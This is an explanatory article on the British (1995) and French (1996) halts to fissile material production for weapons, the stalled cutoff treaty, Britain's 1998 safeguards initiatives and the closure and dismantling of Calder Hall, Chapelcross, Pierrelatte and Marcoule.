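# The British and French halts to fissile material production and the dismantling of Pierrelatte and Marcoule

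## What do fissile material plants make, and what does stopping them change?

Fissile material can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. The kinds used in weapons are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates chemically from used reactor fuel. Britain announced in April 1995 that it had stopped making fissile material for weapons. France stopped in 1996 and also decided to dismantle the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley, and the reactors and reprocessing plant at Marcoule, farther down the river, where it had made the material. In 2008 and 2009 French officials showed the sites to diplomats, independent experts and journalists.

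Arms control efforts have targeted such plants for decades. The United States first proposed an end to production in the early 1950s, hoping to stop the Soviet Union's, as Delpech, Dunn and colleagues recount in *Halting the Production of Fissile Materials for Nuclear Weapons* (1994). A halt is attractive because it stops what *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of specialists from sixteen countries, calls the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon.

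### Two routes to a bomb's core

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. More than 99% of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235, the only one of the two that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, enrichment plants have to separate them by weight. Pierrelatte did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly faster. Newer plants spin the gas in centrifuges. Uranium is called highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons usually use about 90%, which is called weapon-grade.

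The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 that leaves it in the product and the waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, so if the waste still contains 0.3%, each kilogram of 90% uranium requires (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. Enriching those 218 kilograms to 4%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, takes about two thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90%, because it removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. A dedicated plant, one that a state builds and runs for weapons material, therefore has a good deal in common with a civil one.

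The second route produces plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Engineers estimate that a reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so one running at 100 megawatts for 300 days makes somewhat under 30 kilograms. That plutonium sits inside intensely radioactive fuel and must be extracted by reprocessing. Working behind thick shielding, operators dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and use an organic solvent to separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste. A state needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant to make separated plutonium, so losing either one stops production.

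Whether plutonium is weapon-grade depends mainly on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. If it stays in for long, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously, releasing neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Weapon designers prefer less than about 7% plutonium-240, so operators of military reactors take the fuel out early, while fuel in a power station stays in for years. Plutonium with a higher share of plutonium-240 can still be used in weapons, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials treats all of the world's separated plutonium as weapon-usable, including plutonium from power stations.

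Most modern warheads also need tritium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen. Tritium cannot sustain a chain reaction, so it is not a fissile material. Designers place a little of it inside the core, mixed with deuterium, another hydrogen isotope. As the core starts to explode, the heat fuses the two gases, which releases a burst of neutrons that splits far more of the plutonium or uranium than would otherwise split. Reactors make tritium by irradiating lithium. It decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, so a store of it loses about 5.5% a year and three quarters in 25 years. A state that means to keep its warheads must therefore keep replacing their tritium. Doing so breaks no promise about fissile material, so some military reactors may keep running after a halt to fissile production.

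### Stock and flow

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years, so for policy purposes, material already made lasts forever. Stopping production keeps a stockpile from growing but does not shrink it. For example, a hypothetical state that holds 5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and makes another quarter of a tonne each year would have 10 tonnes after 20 years. If it stopped production now, it would still have 5 tonnes.

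Five tonnes of plutonium is enough for a large arsenal. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculated that if the United States and Russia each cut their arsenals to 1,000 warheads, each could manage with 5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 30 tonnes of HEU, including material for research and working inventory. The invented state could maintain such an arsenal indefinitely by recovering plutonium from old warheads and putting it into new ones.

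Real stocks are far larger. In mid-2008 the Panel estimated that the world had 1,670 tonnes of HEU, give or take 300, and about 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, around half of it civilian. Most of the uncertainty about HEU arose because Russia had never declared how much it made during the Cold War. At 30 tonnes per 1,000 warheads, the 300-tonne uncertainty alone is equivalent to the HEU for about 10,000 warheads.

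Whether halting production is a sacrifice or a saving for a state therefore depends on how much material it already has. Thérèse Delpech, then a deputy head of international relations at the French atomic energy commission, made this argument in 1994 about the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-armed. The United States and Russia had so much material that a ban would hardly constrain them, and they could present it as disarmament even though they would have stopped production anyway. France and Britain had smaller arsenals and much smaller stocks, and they also had nuclear submarines to consider. China believed a ban would freeze it at a serious disadvantage. Delpech's institution had an interest in the outcome, but the differences in stocks are hard to dispute.

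### Four ways to bind future production

The simplest constraint is a declaration by a government that it has stopped production, usually called a production halt or moratorium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, by 2008 the United States, Britain, Russia, France and North Korea had officially announced an end to production for weapons, and China had indicated unofficially that it had stopped too. A government can withdraw such a statement as freely as it made it. North Korea, for example, restarted its Yongbyon reactor in 2013. An unofficial signal is weaker still, because other governments have no text to hold the country to. *Strat View 2026* (2026), from CISS, a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, records that a US representative has more recently singled out China as the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium.

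Under safeguards, inspectors from an international body, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), check a state's accounts of its nuclear material and visit its plants. They cannot stop production by force, but they can make it likely that other states will find out about it. How well this works depends on the plant's past. At an enrichment plant that has never made HEU, an inspector can wipe a surface with a cloth and send the dust to a laboratory, where a single particle of HEU would reveal that the plant had made some. At a plant that once made HEU, old particles make the result harder to interpret. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought that isotopic signatures might separate old particles from new, and that laboratories could date the particles where production had ended more than twenty years earlier. At reprocessing plants already in operation, inspectors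 can no longer see all the pipework behind the concrete or enter the most radioactive areas.

Shut-down plants are much easier to watch than operating ones. The Panel proposed monitoring them with seals, cameras, radiation detectors and periodic visits, and with satellite images where useful.

Dismantling removes the means of production, partly or completely. A plant that has only had its power switched off can restart quickly, but not one that has lost its pumps and barriers, even if the building still stands. Patrick O'Sullivan, in a University of York working paper of March 2024, proposes a threshold of practical irreversibility, which a plant reaches when its owners have removed or destroyed its essential equipment. He reasons by analogy with civil safeguards. The IAEA keeps inspecting a civil plant after it closes because the operator might start it again. Inspections end when the equipment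 essential to the plant's use has gone or no longer works, so that nobody could handle nuclear material there and using the plant again would mean building a new one.

A plant may meet this definition decades before it has been fully cleaned and demolished. The definition also applies only to the plant, so the state that owned it may keep its engineers, drawings and stock of material, and perhaps a civil plant that could do similar work. The word "practical" matters because a rich state with nuclear expertise can always build again. Dismantling makes a return to production slower, more expensive and harder to hide.

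Delpech noted that the treaty ban under discussion in 1994 would have a legal force that a unilateral declaration lacks. It could also bind several rivals at once, so that no state had to stop alone, and give inspectors a right of entry that did not depend on the host state's goodwill. But states must first agree on a treaty, and most arms control treaties allow a party to withdraw.

These constraints often occur together, but none guarantees another. A government may sign a treaty while keeping its plants in working order, or dismantle its plants without signing any treaty.

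### The treaty that states have not negotiated

The Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) would ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, but not for naval reactor fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials noted in 2008 that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India all used reactors to drive naval vessels, and that four or five of these countries fuelled them with highly enriched uranium (HEU). Inspectors would have to make sure that no naval fuel went into bombs, without learning secret details of the fuel's design.

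In December 1993 the United Nations General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling for such a treaty. The task of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, and the first dispute there was over whether the treaty should cover existing stocks or only future production. Pakistan, which had less material than India, wanted stocks included, and its insistence prevented the Conference from adopting a mandate in September 1994, according to Delpech and colleagues. A reasonable argument for including stocks was that a ban on future production alone might seem to approve whatever states had already made, a risk that Delpech raised about undeclared nuclear powers in particular.

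In March 1995 the Conference agreed on a mandate for a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty". The Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, had won agreement by leaving the question of stocks open, so that any delegation could raise it once talks began. The mandate did not lead to a treaty, and neither did a call by the parties to the NPT in 2000 for immediate negotiations, to finish within five years.

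Verification was also disputed. In 2006 the United States submitted a draft treaty without international inspection, arguing that even extensive and costly measures would not give it high confidence that others were complying. The International Panel on Fissile Materials disagreed and drafted an alternative that would ban new production for weapons under IAEA inspection. It would also forbid states to turn civil stocks, surplus military stocks or naval fuel into warheads, but would leave the material in existing arsenals where it was. The Panel judged that inspections could cost less than the IAEA then spent on all its safeguards, and that the cost would fall as states shut down and dismantled their remaining military plants.

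Neither quarrel has ended, and the treaty has still not been negotiated in late 2026. The NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) includes a March 2022 decision in which the members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament's *Agenda for the 2026 session* (2026) has no separate item for fissile material, which falls under the heading of nuclear disarmament. In August Pakistan took over as the session's last president. APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports that Pakistan's ambassador, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, denied that the Conference's machinery was to blame and compared it to a bus whose passengers cannot agree where to go.

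The NPT offered a second forum this year. Its 191 parties normally meet every five years to review it, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Britain, the European Union and seventeen other states sponsored a working paper for this review cycle, *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*. The twelve states of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative had also submitted papers on subjects including the cutoff treaty, as they noted in *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference*. The conference closed on 22 May, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) attribute the failure chiefly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over wording about Iran's nuclear programme. They also report that the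 five nuclear-weapon states, though divided on much else, worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The next review conference is due in 2031, thirty-six years after the Geneva mandate.

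## What did Britain stop in 1995, and what did it keep the right to do?

Douglas Hurd, then Britain's foreign secretary, announced the British production halt in New York on 18 April 1995, where the parties to the NPT had met to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. He mentioned the halt in a single sentence of his speech, saying that, to remove any doubts about Britain's commitment to a cutoff treaty, he could announce that "the United Kingdom has ceased the production of fissile material for explosive purposes" (Hurd 1995, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review*).

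Britain wanted the treaty extended indefinitely and without conditions. Many non-aligned states thought the five nuclear-weapon states had disarmed too slowly, and hoped to keep up the pressure by renewing the treaty for limited periods. Usborne (1995), in *Britain bans fissile material for weapons*, a report for the *Independent*, wrote that Hurd was addressing these critics and that his remarks were more symbolic than practical. Among the nuclear-weapon states, only the United States and Russia had made such a commitment before. But according to Usborne, Britain had barely produced any weapons material since 1979 and had been recycling old warheads instead.

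Hurd said that Britain had already stopped production but made no promise about the future of its plants, although Usborne described the announcement as a formal commitment to end production. The announcement covered only production "for explosive purposes", so Britain remained free to make fuel for its submarines and to separate plutonium from civil power stations.

Members of Parliament soon asked for details, and Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, records the ministers' replies. On 27 April one member asked about the news that Britain "is to cease" production at its Calder Hall and Chapelcross reactors. David Davis, a Foreign Office minister, replied that it "has ceased". On 1 May Paul Flynn asked when this had happened, and Davis answered, "It is not our practice to disclose details of past production." Llew Smith asked what arrangements the government would make for international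 inspectors to verify the halt. Davis named none, but said that the announcement showed Britain's commitment to a treaty, that negotiations should begin in Geneva in June, and that the treaty should include "appropriate verification arrangements". In June a defence minister, Lord Henley, declined to comment on the size of the military stocks.

Other governments therefore knew that production had stopped, but not when, or how much material Britain had. They had only Hurd's statement as evidence of the halt, because Britain had left verification to the future treaty.

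Inspectors already visited some British sites. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, applied safeguards to all civil nuclear material in the European Union, and the IAEA could choose plants to inspect from a list Britain gave it. *The United Kingdom and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a UK Government paper for the New York conference, names the places the IAEA had chosen. They were fuel ponds and plutonium stores at Sellafield, the complex on the Cumbrian coast where Britain separated its plutonium, and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst in Cheshire. None of these was a reactor that had made weapons plutonium. Calder Hall and its fuel came under safeguards in 1996, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard (2000), so inspectors could begin to check one important part of the halt about a year after Hurd announced it.

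### When production really ended

Britain made its first weapons plutonium in two reactors at Windscale, as Sellafield was then called, until a fire closed them in 1957. It then relied on Calder Hall, on the same site, and Chapelcross in southern Scotland. Each had four reactors that also supplied electricity, and the operators could switch between making weapons plutonium and generating power by changing how long the fuel stayed in the reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in 2010 that each tonne of fuel produced about 400 megawatt-days of heat when used for weapons plutonium and 4,500 when used for electricity. It found that Chapelcross had produced plutonium for weapons until 1964, and Calder Hall, on and off, until 1989.

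The government's own account, *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), gives no end date, but its record of plutonium moving in and out of Aldermaston offers a clue. Aldermaston, in southern England, is where Britain makes the fissile parts of its warheads. In the three years to March 1989, Sellafield sent almost no plutonium there. Over the next six years it sent between 171 and 271 kilograms a year, about 1.25 tonnes in all, which is more than a third of the stock Britain held for weapons in 1999. The last of those years ended less than three weeks before Hurd's speech. Sellafield sent another 21 kilograms the following year and then almost nothing again.

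These deliveries are hard to reconcile with the view that Britain had produced almost no weapons material since 1979. But they do not show that the reactors were still making it in the 1990s, because fuel has to cool before reprocessing and Sellafield could have stored the plutonium for years before delivering it. The officials did not examine each reactor's output or follow the fuel through reprocessing, because nobody had kept consolidated records that would have made this easy.

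Later ministers were no more precise. In Hansard (2003), a trade minister said that Britain had stopped producing and separating weapons plutonium before 1995, while Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords in Hansard that production for defence purposes ceased in 1995. Most likely, Calder Hall finished its last weapons work in 1989, Sellafield separated and delivered the plutonium over the next few years, and Hurd announced the halt when the deliveries were almost complete. Britain gave up little by stopping then. A defence minister said in Hansard's *nuclear energy* (2002) that the ministry had enough plutonium for its foreseeable needs.

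HEU production had ended a generation earlier. Capenhurst's gaseous diffusion plant began making it in the early 1950s, and the defence secretary, George Robertson, told Parliament in 1999 that Britain had made none for defence since 1962 (Hansard, *highly enriched uranium production*). Britain did consider starting again. In 1980 an earlier defence secretary, Francis Pym, announced a new centrifuge plant at Capenhurst that would make HEU for submarine reactors (Hansard, *uranium plant capenhurst*). His successor, John Nott, changed the plan in 1982 so that a dedicated plant at Capenhurst would enrich the uranium to an intermediate level and the United States would complete the enrichment (Hansard, 1982).

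That plant was working by December 1985, when Norman Lamont said that its product, once the Americans had enriched it further, would meet all Britain's foreseeable defence needs for HEU (Hansard, 1985). The arrangement was unchanged in July 1993, according to Hansard (1993). If the uranium was for submarines, Britain could go on making it in 1995 without contradicting what Hurd had said.

### American uranium

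Britain could do without a large HEU plant because the United States, which had several, supplied it with HEU. Under their Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979 and received 7.5 tonnes of HEU and 6.7 kilograms of tritium in return. Some of the plutonium came from civil power stations. The United States promised in 1964 not to use British civil plutonium in weapons, but the last consignments, from 1975 to 1979, came entirely from military reactors, and the United States used some of that plutonium in warheads.

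Neither government has disclosed how much HEU Britain received after 1980, so the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated the amount from American figures. The United States had declared that 32.2 tonnes of uranium-235 left its HEU stockpile in foreign transfers and classified transactions. Civilian research reactors abroad received 18.6 tonnes, which left up to 13.6 tonnes for foreign military use. France had reportedly received about half a tonne of HEU, and the Panel concluded that virtually all the rest had gone to Britain. If Britain's share was weapon-grade, it must have received at least 14 tonnes of HEU, more than half of the 26.4 tonnes it acquired from all sources.

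The total of 26.4 tonnes comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's six-page report *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006). The ministry withheld the uranium's average enrichment and its division between warheads and submarines, saying these details might reveal how Britain designed its weapons and how its submarines performed. The Panel had to estimate Capenhurst's output from the size of the plant, at 9 to 13 tonnes. This range is consistent with the American figures but too wide to confirm them closely.

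Hurd's sentence covered only what Britain produced, so it did not stop Britain from acquiring material elsewhere. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) points out that the Mutual Defence Agreement expressly allows the United States to transfer nuclear material to Britain for use in atomic weapons. The American supply was limited because the United States stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964 and for any purpose in 1992, and has since drawn on its existing stock.

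### The 1998 initiatives

Britain kept the size of its stocks secret for another three years. In July 1998, the new UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review* (1998) disclosed how much fissile material the armed forces held. The government sent a fuller statement to the IAEA, which circulated it in September as *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998), usually called INFCIRC/570. It lists Britain's "transparency, safeguards and irreversibility initiatives".

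Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to declare the total size of its stocks outside international safeguards. The table shows, in tonnes, what Britain decided to do with them.

| Material | Held outside safeguards | To go under safeguards | To stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 3.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Other plutonium | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| HEU | 21.9 | 0 | 21.9 |
| Other uranium | 15,000 | over 9,000 | under 6,000 |

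Most of the plutonium that Britain gave up, 4.1 tonnes, had never been meant for warheads. Calder Hall and Chapelcross had made it while running for electricity or tritium, and the UK Government described it in its 2000 account as a by-product that the weapons programme had never required. Officials had kept it away from inspectors because anyone who knew how much of it the reactors had made could also have estimated their output of weapon-grade plutonium. Releasing it meant giving up that secrecy, but no material that the weapons programme needed. Nearly all of it was already at Sellafield, where officials brought it under safeguards in July and August 1998.

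The 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium was a small but real reduction. In May 1995 the government had said in Hansard that Britain had no surplus fissile material for explosive purposes. It found a surplus after deciding to keep fewer than 200 operational warheads instead of up to 300. By March 2000 only 73 kilograms of the plutonium had been moved from Aldermaston to Sellafield, and by July 112 kilograms, according to Hansard (2000). The International Panel on Fissile Materials thought Britain could have released far more. It calculated in 2010 that, at 4 kilograms a warhead, the arsenal needed slightly more than one tonne, including working stock, which left about two tonnes with no apparent purpose.

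Britain placed none of the HEU under safeguards. The government transferred the HEU it no longer needed for warheads to the submarine programme. Because that was still a military use, inspectors had no access to it.

The pledge on production mattered more for a cutoff treaty. Chapelcross was still making tritium in 1998, and Sellafield had been reprocessing its used fuel outside safeguards. Britain pledged to put that reprocessing under Euratom safeguards from then on and to let the IAEA inspect it. Inspectors still could not enter the reactors, but they could now watch Sellafield separate the plutonium. The government told the IAEA that all the reprocessing and enrichment Britain planned would now routinely take place under international safeguards. No other nuclear-weapon state had done this, and Britain thought it went a long way towards meeting one of the main requirements of a cutoff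 treaty.

Britain also promised to limit its withdrawals of nuclear material from safeguards, which it could make for national security reasons as a nuclear-weapon state. A minister told Parliament that Britain had given notice of such withdrawals 591 times since 1978 (Hansard, 1998). Most were temporary or involved materials such as depleted uranium for shielding. The government said it would in future withdraw only small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, publish the details and use none of it in weapons.

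The last undertaking was to account for past production, which led to the reports of 2000 and 2006. According to the plutonium report, Aldermaston's records showed 16.83 tonnes received and 13.61 sent away or used up, which should have left 3.22. It actually had 3.51. The unexplained 0.29 tonnes would be enough for about 70 warheads at the Panel's 4 kilograms each. The UK Ministry of Defence blamed poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s, which is plausible, since its accounts from the 1980s onwards were much better. In its summary, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the ministry doubted that any nuclear-weapon state would ever be able to account for all its material with complete accuracy, but it still thought the exercise worthwhile as a sign of good faith.

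### The right to start again

In the IAEA document, the government described the new safeguards on production, then said Britain would "retain our right to resume such production outside of safeguards" until states had agreed a cutoff treaty. Such production meant making fissile material through reprocessing and enrichment. A state has little reason to do that outside safeguards unless it wants the material for military use, whether in warheads or in submarines.

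Britain had likewise kept its legal right to withdraw material it had placed under safeguards. Its promise to use that right sparingly was only a matter of policy, which a later government could change without breaking any agreement. The document also did not require Britain to dismantle any plant, so the word "irreversibility" in its heading overstates what Britain had committed to.

The initiatives did make it harder for Britain to hide a return to production. Its safeguards agreement required it to give notice before withdrawing material. To reprocess or enrich outside safeguards, it would have had to exclude inspectors from its existing plants or build a new one, and other states would probably have noticed either step. Before 1998, Sellafield could have separated weapons plutonium from Chapelcross fuel, and no inspector would have been entitled to see it.

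The government did not explain why it wanted to keep the right. It may not have wanted to give the right up permanently, with nothing in return, when it hoped a treaty would make other states give it up too. The reservation was to last until there was a treaty, and there is still none.

### Why the plants closed

Every British plant that made fissile material for weapons has since closed, but the dates suggest that disarmament had little to do with it.

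Capenhurst's diffusion plant closed in 1982, thirteen years before Hurd's speech, after centrifuges had replaced it. It had made its last HEU in 1962, and its operator had then modified it to make low-enriched fuel for power stations. By 1980 Pym was already calling it outdated. Workers have since decontaminated and demolished most of the plant. From 1994 they melted its scrap metal to test it for radioactivity and sell what was clean enough, as Nuclear Engineering International described. They also recovered leftover HEU. World Nuclear News' *UK stocks of U and Pu reported* attributes a fall of 49 kilograms in Britain's civil HEU during 2006 to the dilution of material from the old plant.

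Calder Hall closed in March 2003 and Chapelcross in June 2004. The halt did not cause Calder Hall's closure, since the plant ran for another eight years as a power station. By the end, its oldest reactor had been running for almost 47 years. Chapelcross was only slightly younger and had gone on making tritium, which the halt allowed.

Sellafield's two reprocessing plants ran longer still, and age and a shrinking workload explain their closures better than the promise Britain made in 1995 does. THORP, which handled fuel from newer British reactors and from foreign customers, closed in 2018. It depended on contracts, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials had reported in 2010 that equipment failures were delaying their completion. B205, which had separated plutonium for both warheads and the civil programme, closed in 2022, according to the Panel's *Countries*. It was built for the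 metal fuel of Britain's first generation of power reactors, all of which had shut by then.

Hurd had stopped additions to the military stock, but civil reprocessing continued for another 27 years, so the country's stock of separated plutonium kept growing. At the end of 2022 Britain owned 116.4 tonnes of civil plutonium, about 36 times the 3.2 tonnes it had kept for weapons. The civil total includes the 4.4 tonnes released by the armed forces.

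Under the plans that the Panel reported in 2010, the graphite cores of the closed reactors at Calder Hall will stay in place until at least 2105 and those at Chapelcross until 2116. Leaving them there could help inspectors. Neutrons change the traces of other elements in graphite, so samples from a core can show roughly how much plutonium a reactor made over its lifetime. Researchers have tested the method successfully on a reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. The Panel urged Britain to let international inspectors use the closed plants to check its declarations.

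### Safeguards after Euratom

When Britain wrote the 1998 pledges, it relied on inspectors from Euratom and the IAEA, with Euratom doing most of the inspections. In 2000 Euratom's staff were at Sellafield almost continuously and visited the fuel factory at Springfields, in Lancashire, every week. The IAEA had the right to inspect any plant on Britain's list but chose only some of them, so Britain could make material "liable to inspection" by the IAEA without the agency ever inspecting it.

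Britain left Euratom as part of its departure from the European Union, which ended the Euratom safeguards that had covered all of its civil material, including plutonium. A British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, now runs the domestic system of accounts and inspections, but a national regulator cannot reassure other governments in the way Euratom could. The IAEA can still inspect under a new agreement, INFCIRC/951, which like the old one is a voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state, but it selects which plants to visit.

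The new agreement also preserves the right of withdrawal. If the centrifuge plant at Capenhurst produced material for military use, Britain could still legally withdraw it from IAEA safeguards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. This right now matters in practice because in June 2026 the British government asked Urenco, the consortium that runs the plant, to help it make reactor fuel for defence.

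## What did France decide in 1992 and 1996?

France stopped making plutonium for weapons in November 1992, according to a chronology in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons*. By then President François Mitterrand had proposed a disarmament plan, suspended French nuclear tests and taken France into the NPT. He seems not to have made a public pledge about plutonium, since the *Independent* did not include France among the states that had made one by April 1995.

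France's 1992 halt covered plutonium for weapons but not HEU, which Pierrelatte went on making. The three reactors France had built at Marcoule to make plutonium had already closed by 1984, according to its *Dismantling of plants for the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2010), a paper for that year's NPT review conference. Any later military plutonium had to come from reactors used mainly for other purposes, such as Marcoule's two Célestin reactors, which mainly made tritium. UP1, the reprocessing plant at Marcoule, separated no more military plutonium after 1992 but stayed open for another five years.

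### The announcement

Jacques Chirac succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995 and a month later announced a last series of eight nuclear tests in the Pacific. He stopped after six. On 29 January 1996, two days after the sixth, he declared on television that French testing had ended for good.

The evidence favours 22 February 1996 as the date when Chirac announced the halt to fissile material production. *Major military maneuvers*, an unsigned bulletin from the time, lists the halt first among the measures he announced that day in a television interview about his defence reform. A 1996 report to the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, confirms that he outlined the military programme on television that day, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials gives the same date for the halt. *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an exhibition text that France's atomic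 energy commission (CEA) produced in April 2026, dates the closure of the fissile material plants to January 1996. However, the words it quotes from Chirac's address that month concern only the nuclear tests, as does the opening of the address in *France Announces End to Nuclear Testing* (1996).

Chirac spoke again on 23 February, at the École militaire in Paris, which is probably why the Federation of American Scientists dates the announcement to that day. The CEA may have confused the closure of the plants with that of the Pacific test site, which it also dates to the end of January.

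Britain had already stopped production when Hurd announced its halt, but Pierrelatte kept producing HEU for four months after Chirac's announcement, until 30 June 1996. UP1 closed at the end of 1997.

### A smaller arsenal that needed no tests

The plants were a small part of the largest reform of French defence in thirty years. Chirac ended conscription and planned to cut the armed forces from about 500,000 people to 350,000. He also gave up all of France's land-based nuclear missiles. Joëlle Bourgois, then France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, counted 18 strategic missiles on the Plateau d'Albion in the south-east and 30 short-range mobile missiles called Hadès. The Hadès had become an embarrassment. Former prime minister Michel Rocard wrote in 1996 that the Germans had pointed out that a missile of that range could only destroy Germany. France kept four missile submarines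 and aircraft carrying nuclear missiles.

Chirac also closed the Pacific test site, which workers had finished dismantling by August 1998. France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened, 24 September 1996, and ratified it in April 1998. The last tests had prepared France to stop testing by giving its designers the data to maintain and renew warheads through computer simulation and laboratory experiments, a programme that officially began in April 1996. France thus gave up both testing and fissile material production just after getting what it needed from them.

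French governments justify the size of their arsenal by a principle they call strict sufficiency. France's *Nuclear disarmament* (2010), another paper for the review conference, defines it as keeping the arsenal at the lowest level compatible with the strategic environment and foreseeable threats, while preserving a credible deterrent. Chirac appealed to "sufficiency and credibility" in his speech of 23 February. The CEA describes the dismantling of the plants as consistent with the principle, since a state that wants only the warheads it needs has no reason to make material for more.

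But the principle sets no number. The president judges what is sufficient, and if he thinks the threat has grown, he can use the same principle to justify a larger arsenal. In the 2010 paper, France reserved the right to decide "in a sovereign manner" how fast it would reduce its forces.

### Why France could stop

The best evidence of motive comes from *The new-style Armed Forces*, an outline of the 1996 reform written from the government's standpoint. In one sentence, it attributes the closure of the two plants to lower requirements, the level of stocks and France's ability to reuse material from dismantled weapons, reasons that all amount to France already having enough fissile material.

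The available estimates support this. France has not published the size of its military stocks, so the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates them. It thinks France made about 7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, used about one tonne in tests and has about 6 left, give or take one. It puts the military HEU at 25 tonnes, give or take 6. At the amounts per warhead the Panel uses for American and Russian arsenals, the plutonium would be enough for about 1,200 warheads and the HEU for about 800. France declared in 2008 that it had fewer than 300 warheads after halving its arsenal, so it cannot have needed material for many more than 600 beforehand. French warheads may use more or less material than American ones, but the estimated stocks exceed that need by a wide margin.

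The CEA calls the production halt a quantitative freeze on the arsenal, alongside the qualitative freeze imposed by the test ban, but the halt froze only the supply of material. After President Macron announced new warheads in 2026, the minister Catherine Vautrin said that the uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War would be fully sufficient to make them, as quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new* (2026).

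Saving money was one motive for the reform as a whole. Chirac told his interviewer that "we live in a time when we have to cut our spending", and the government reduced planned spending on military equipment from 104 billion francs a year to about 86 billion. Nobody published a separate estimate of what closing the plants would save. Cost helps explain why France closed plants whose material it no longer needed, but it is a weaker explanation for dismantling them. By 2010 France estimated that dismantling would cost €6 billion, or about 39 billion francs, of which it had spent a third.

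Bourgois described this expense as a huge financial sacrifice, but, ignoring inflation, it is a little under half of one year's equipment spending in the reformed defence budget, and France was to spread it over four decades. Part of the cost would have fallen on France whatever Chirac had decided, because any owner of a contaminated plant must eventually pay to clean it up.

The plants were also old. UP1 dated from 1958 and Pierrelatte from the mid-1960s, and keeping them running much longer would probably have required expensive renovation. It is reasonable to guess that this influenced the government, but the 1996 outline does not list age among its reasons.

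The case for a diplomatic motive rests mostly on timing. Chirac announced a set of disarmament measures less than a month after the nuclear tests ended, and the bulletin *Major military maneuvers* linked them to a campaign for a global test ban. The Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban* reported that Japan and Australia had led protests against the tests, consumers had boycotted French goods, and the government was worried about $17 billion of annual exports to the Asia-Pacific region. In Time's *An Exclusive Talk with Jacques Chirac*, from late 1995, Chirac called the reactions overestimated and said that French sales abroad had not suffered, but a president defending an unpopular policy would be expected to say so.

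Two facts count against diplomacy as the main reason. France had ended plutonium production in 1992, before its renewed tests caused any quarrel. The plants also attracted little attention, even from people who followed the subject. In October 1996, Rocard (1996) reviewed Chirac's nuclear decisions in *Communication de M. Michel Rocard sur le désarmement nucléaire et la non-prolifération*, including those on the test site and the Albion missiles, but left out the production plants. The wish to recover goodwill may explain why Chirac presented the closures as disarmament, but it does not explain why France could do without the plants.

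France's civil nuclear industry made the decision less risky. In 1996, as now, France enriched uranium for power stations next to the old military plant and reprocessed their used fuel at La Hague in Normandy. French engineers would therefore keep most of the relevant skills after the military plants had gone. Chirac's advisers must have known this, but there is no good evidence that it influenced them.

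### A president's word

Chirac announced a permanent end to production. In its 2010 papers, France said it was observing a "moratorium", a weaker word that usually means a suspension. Either way, the commitment was a decision by the president.

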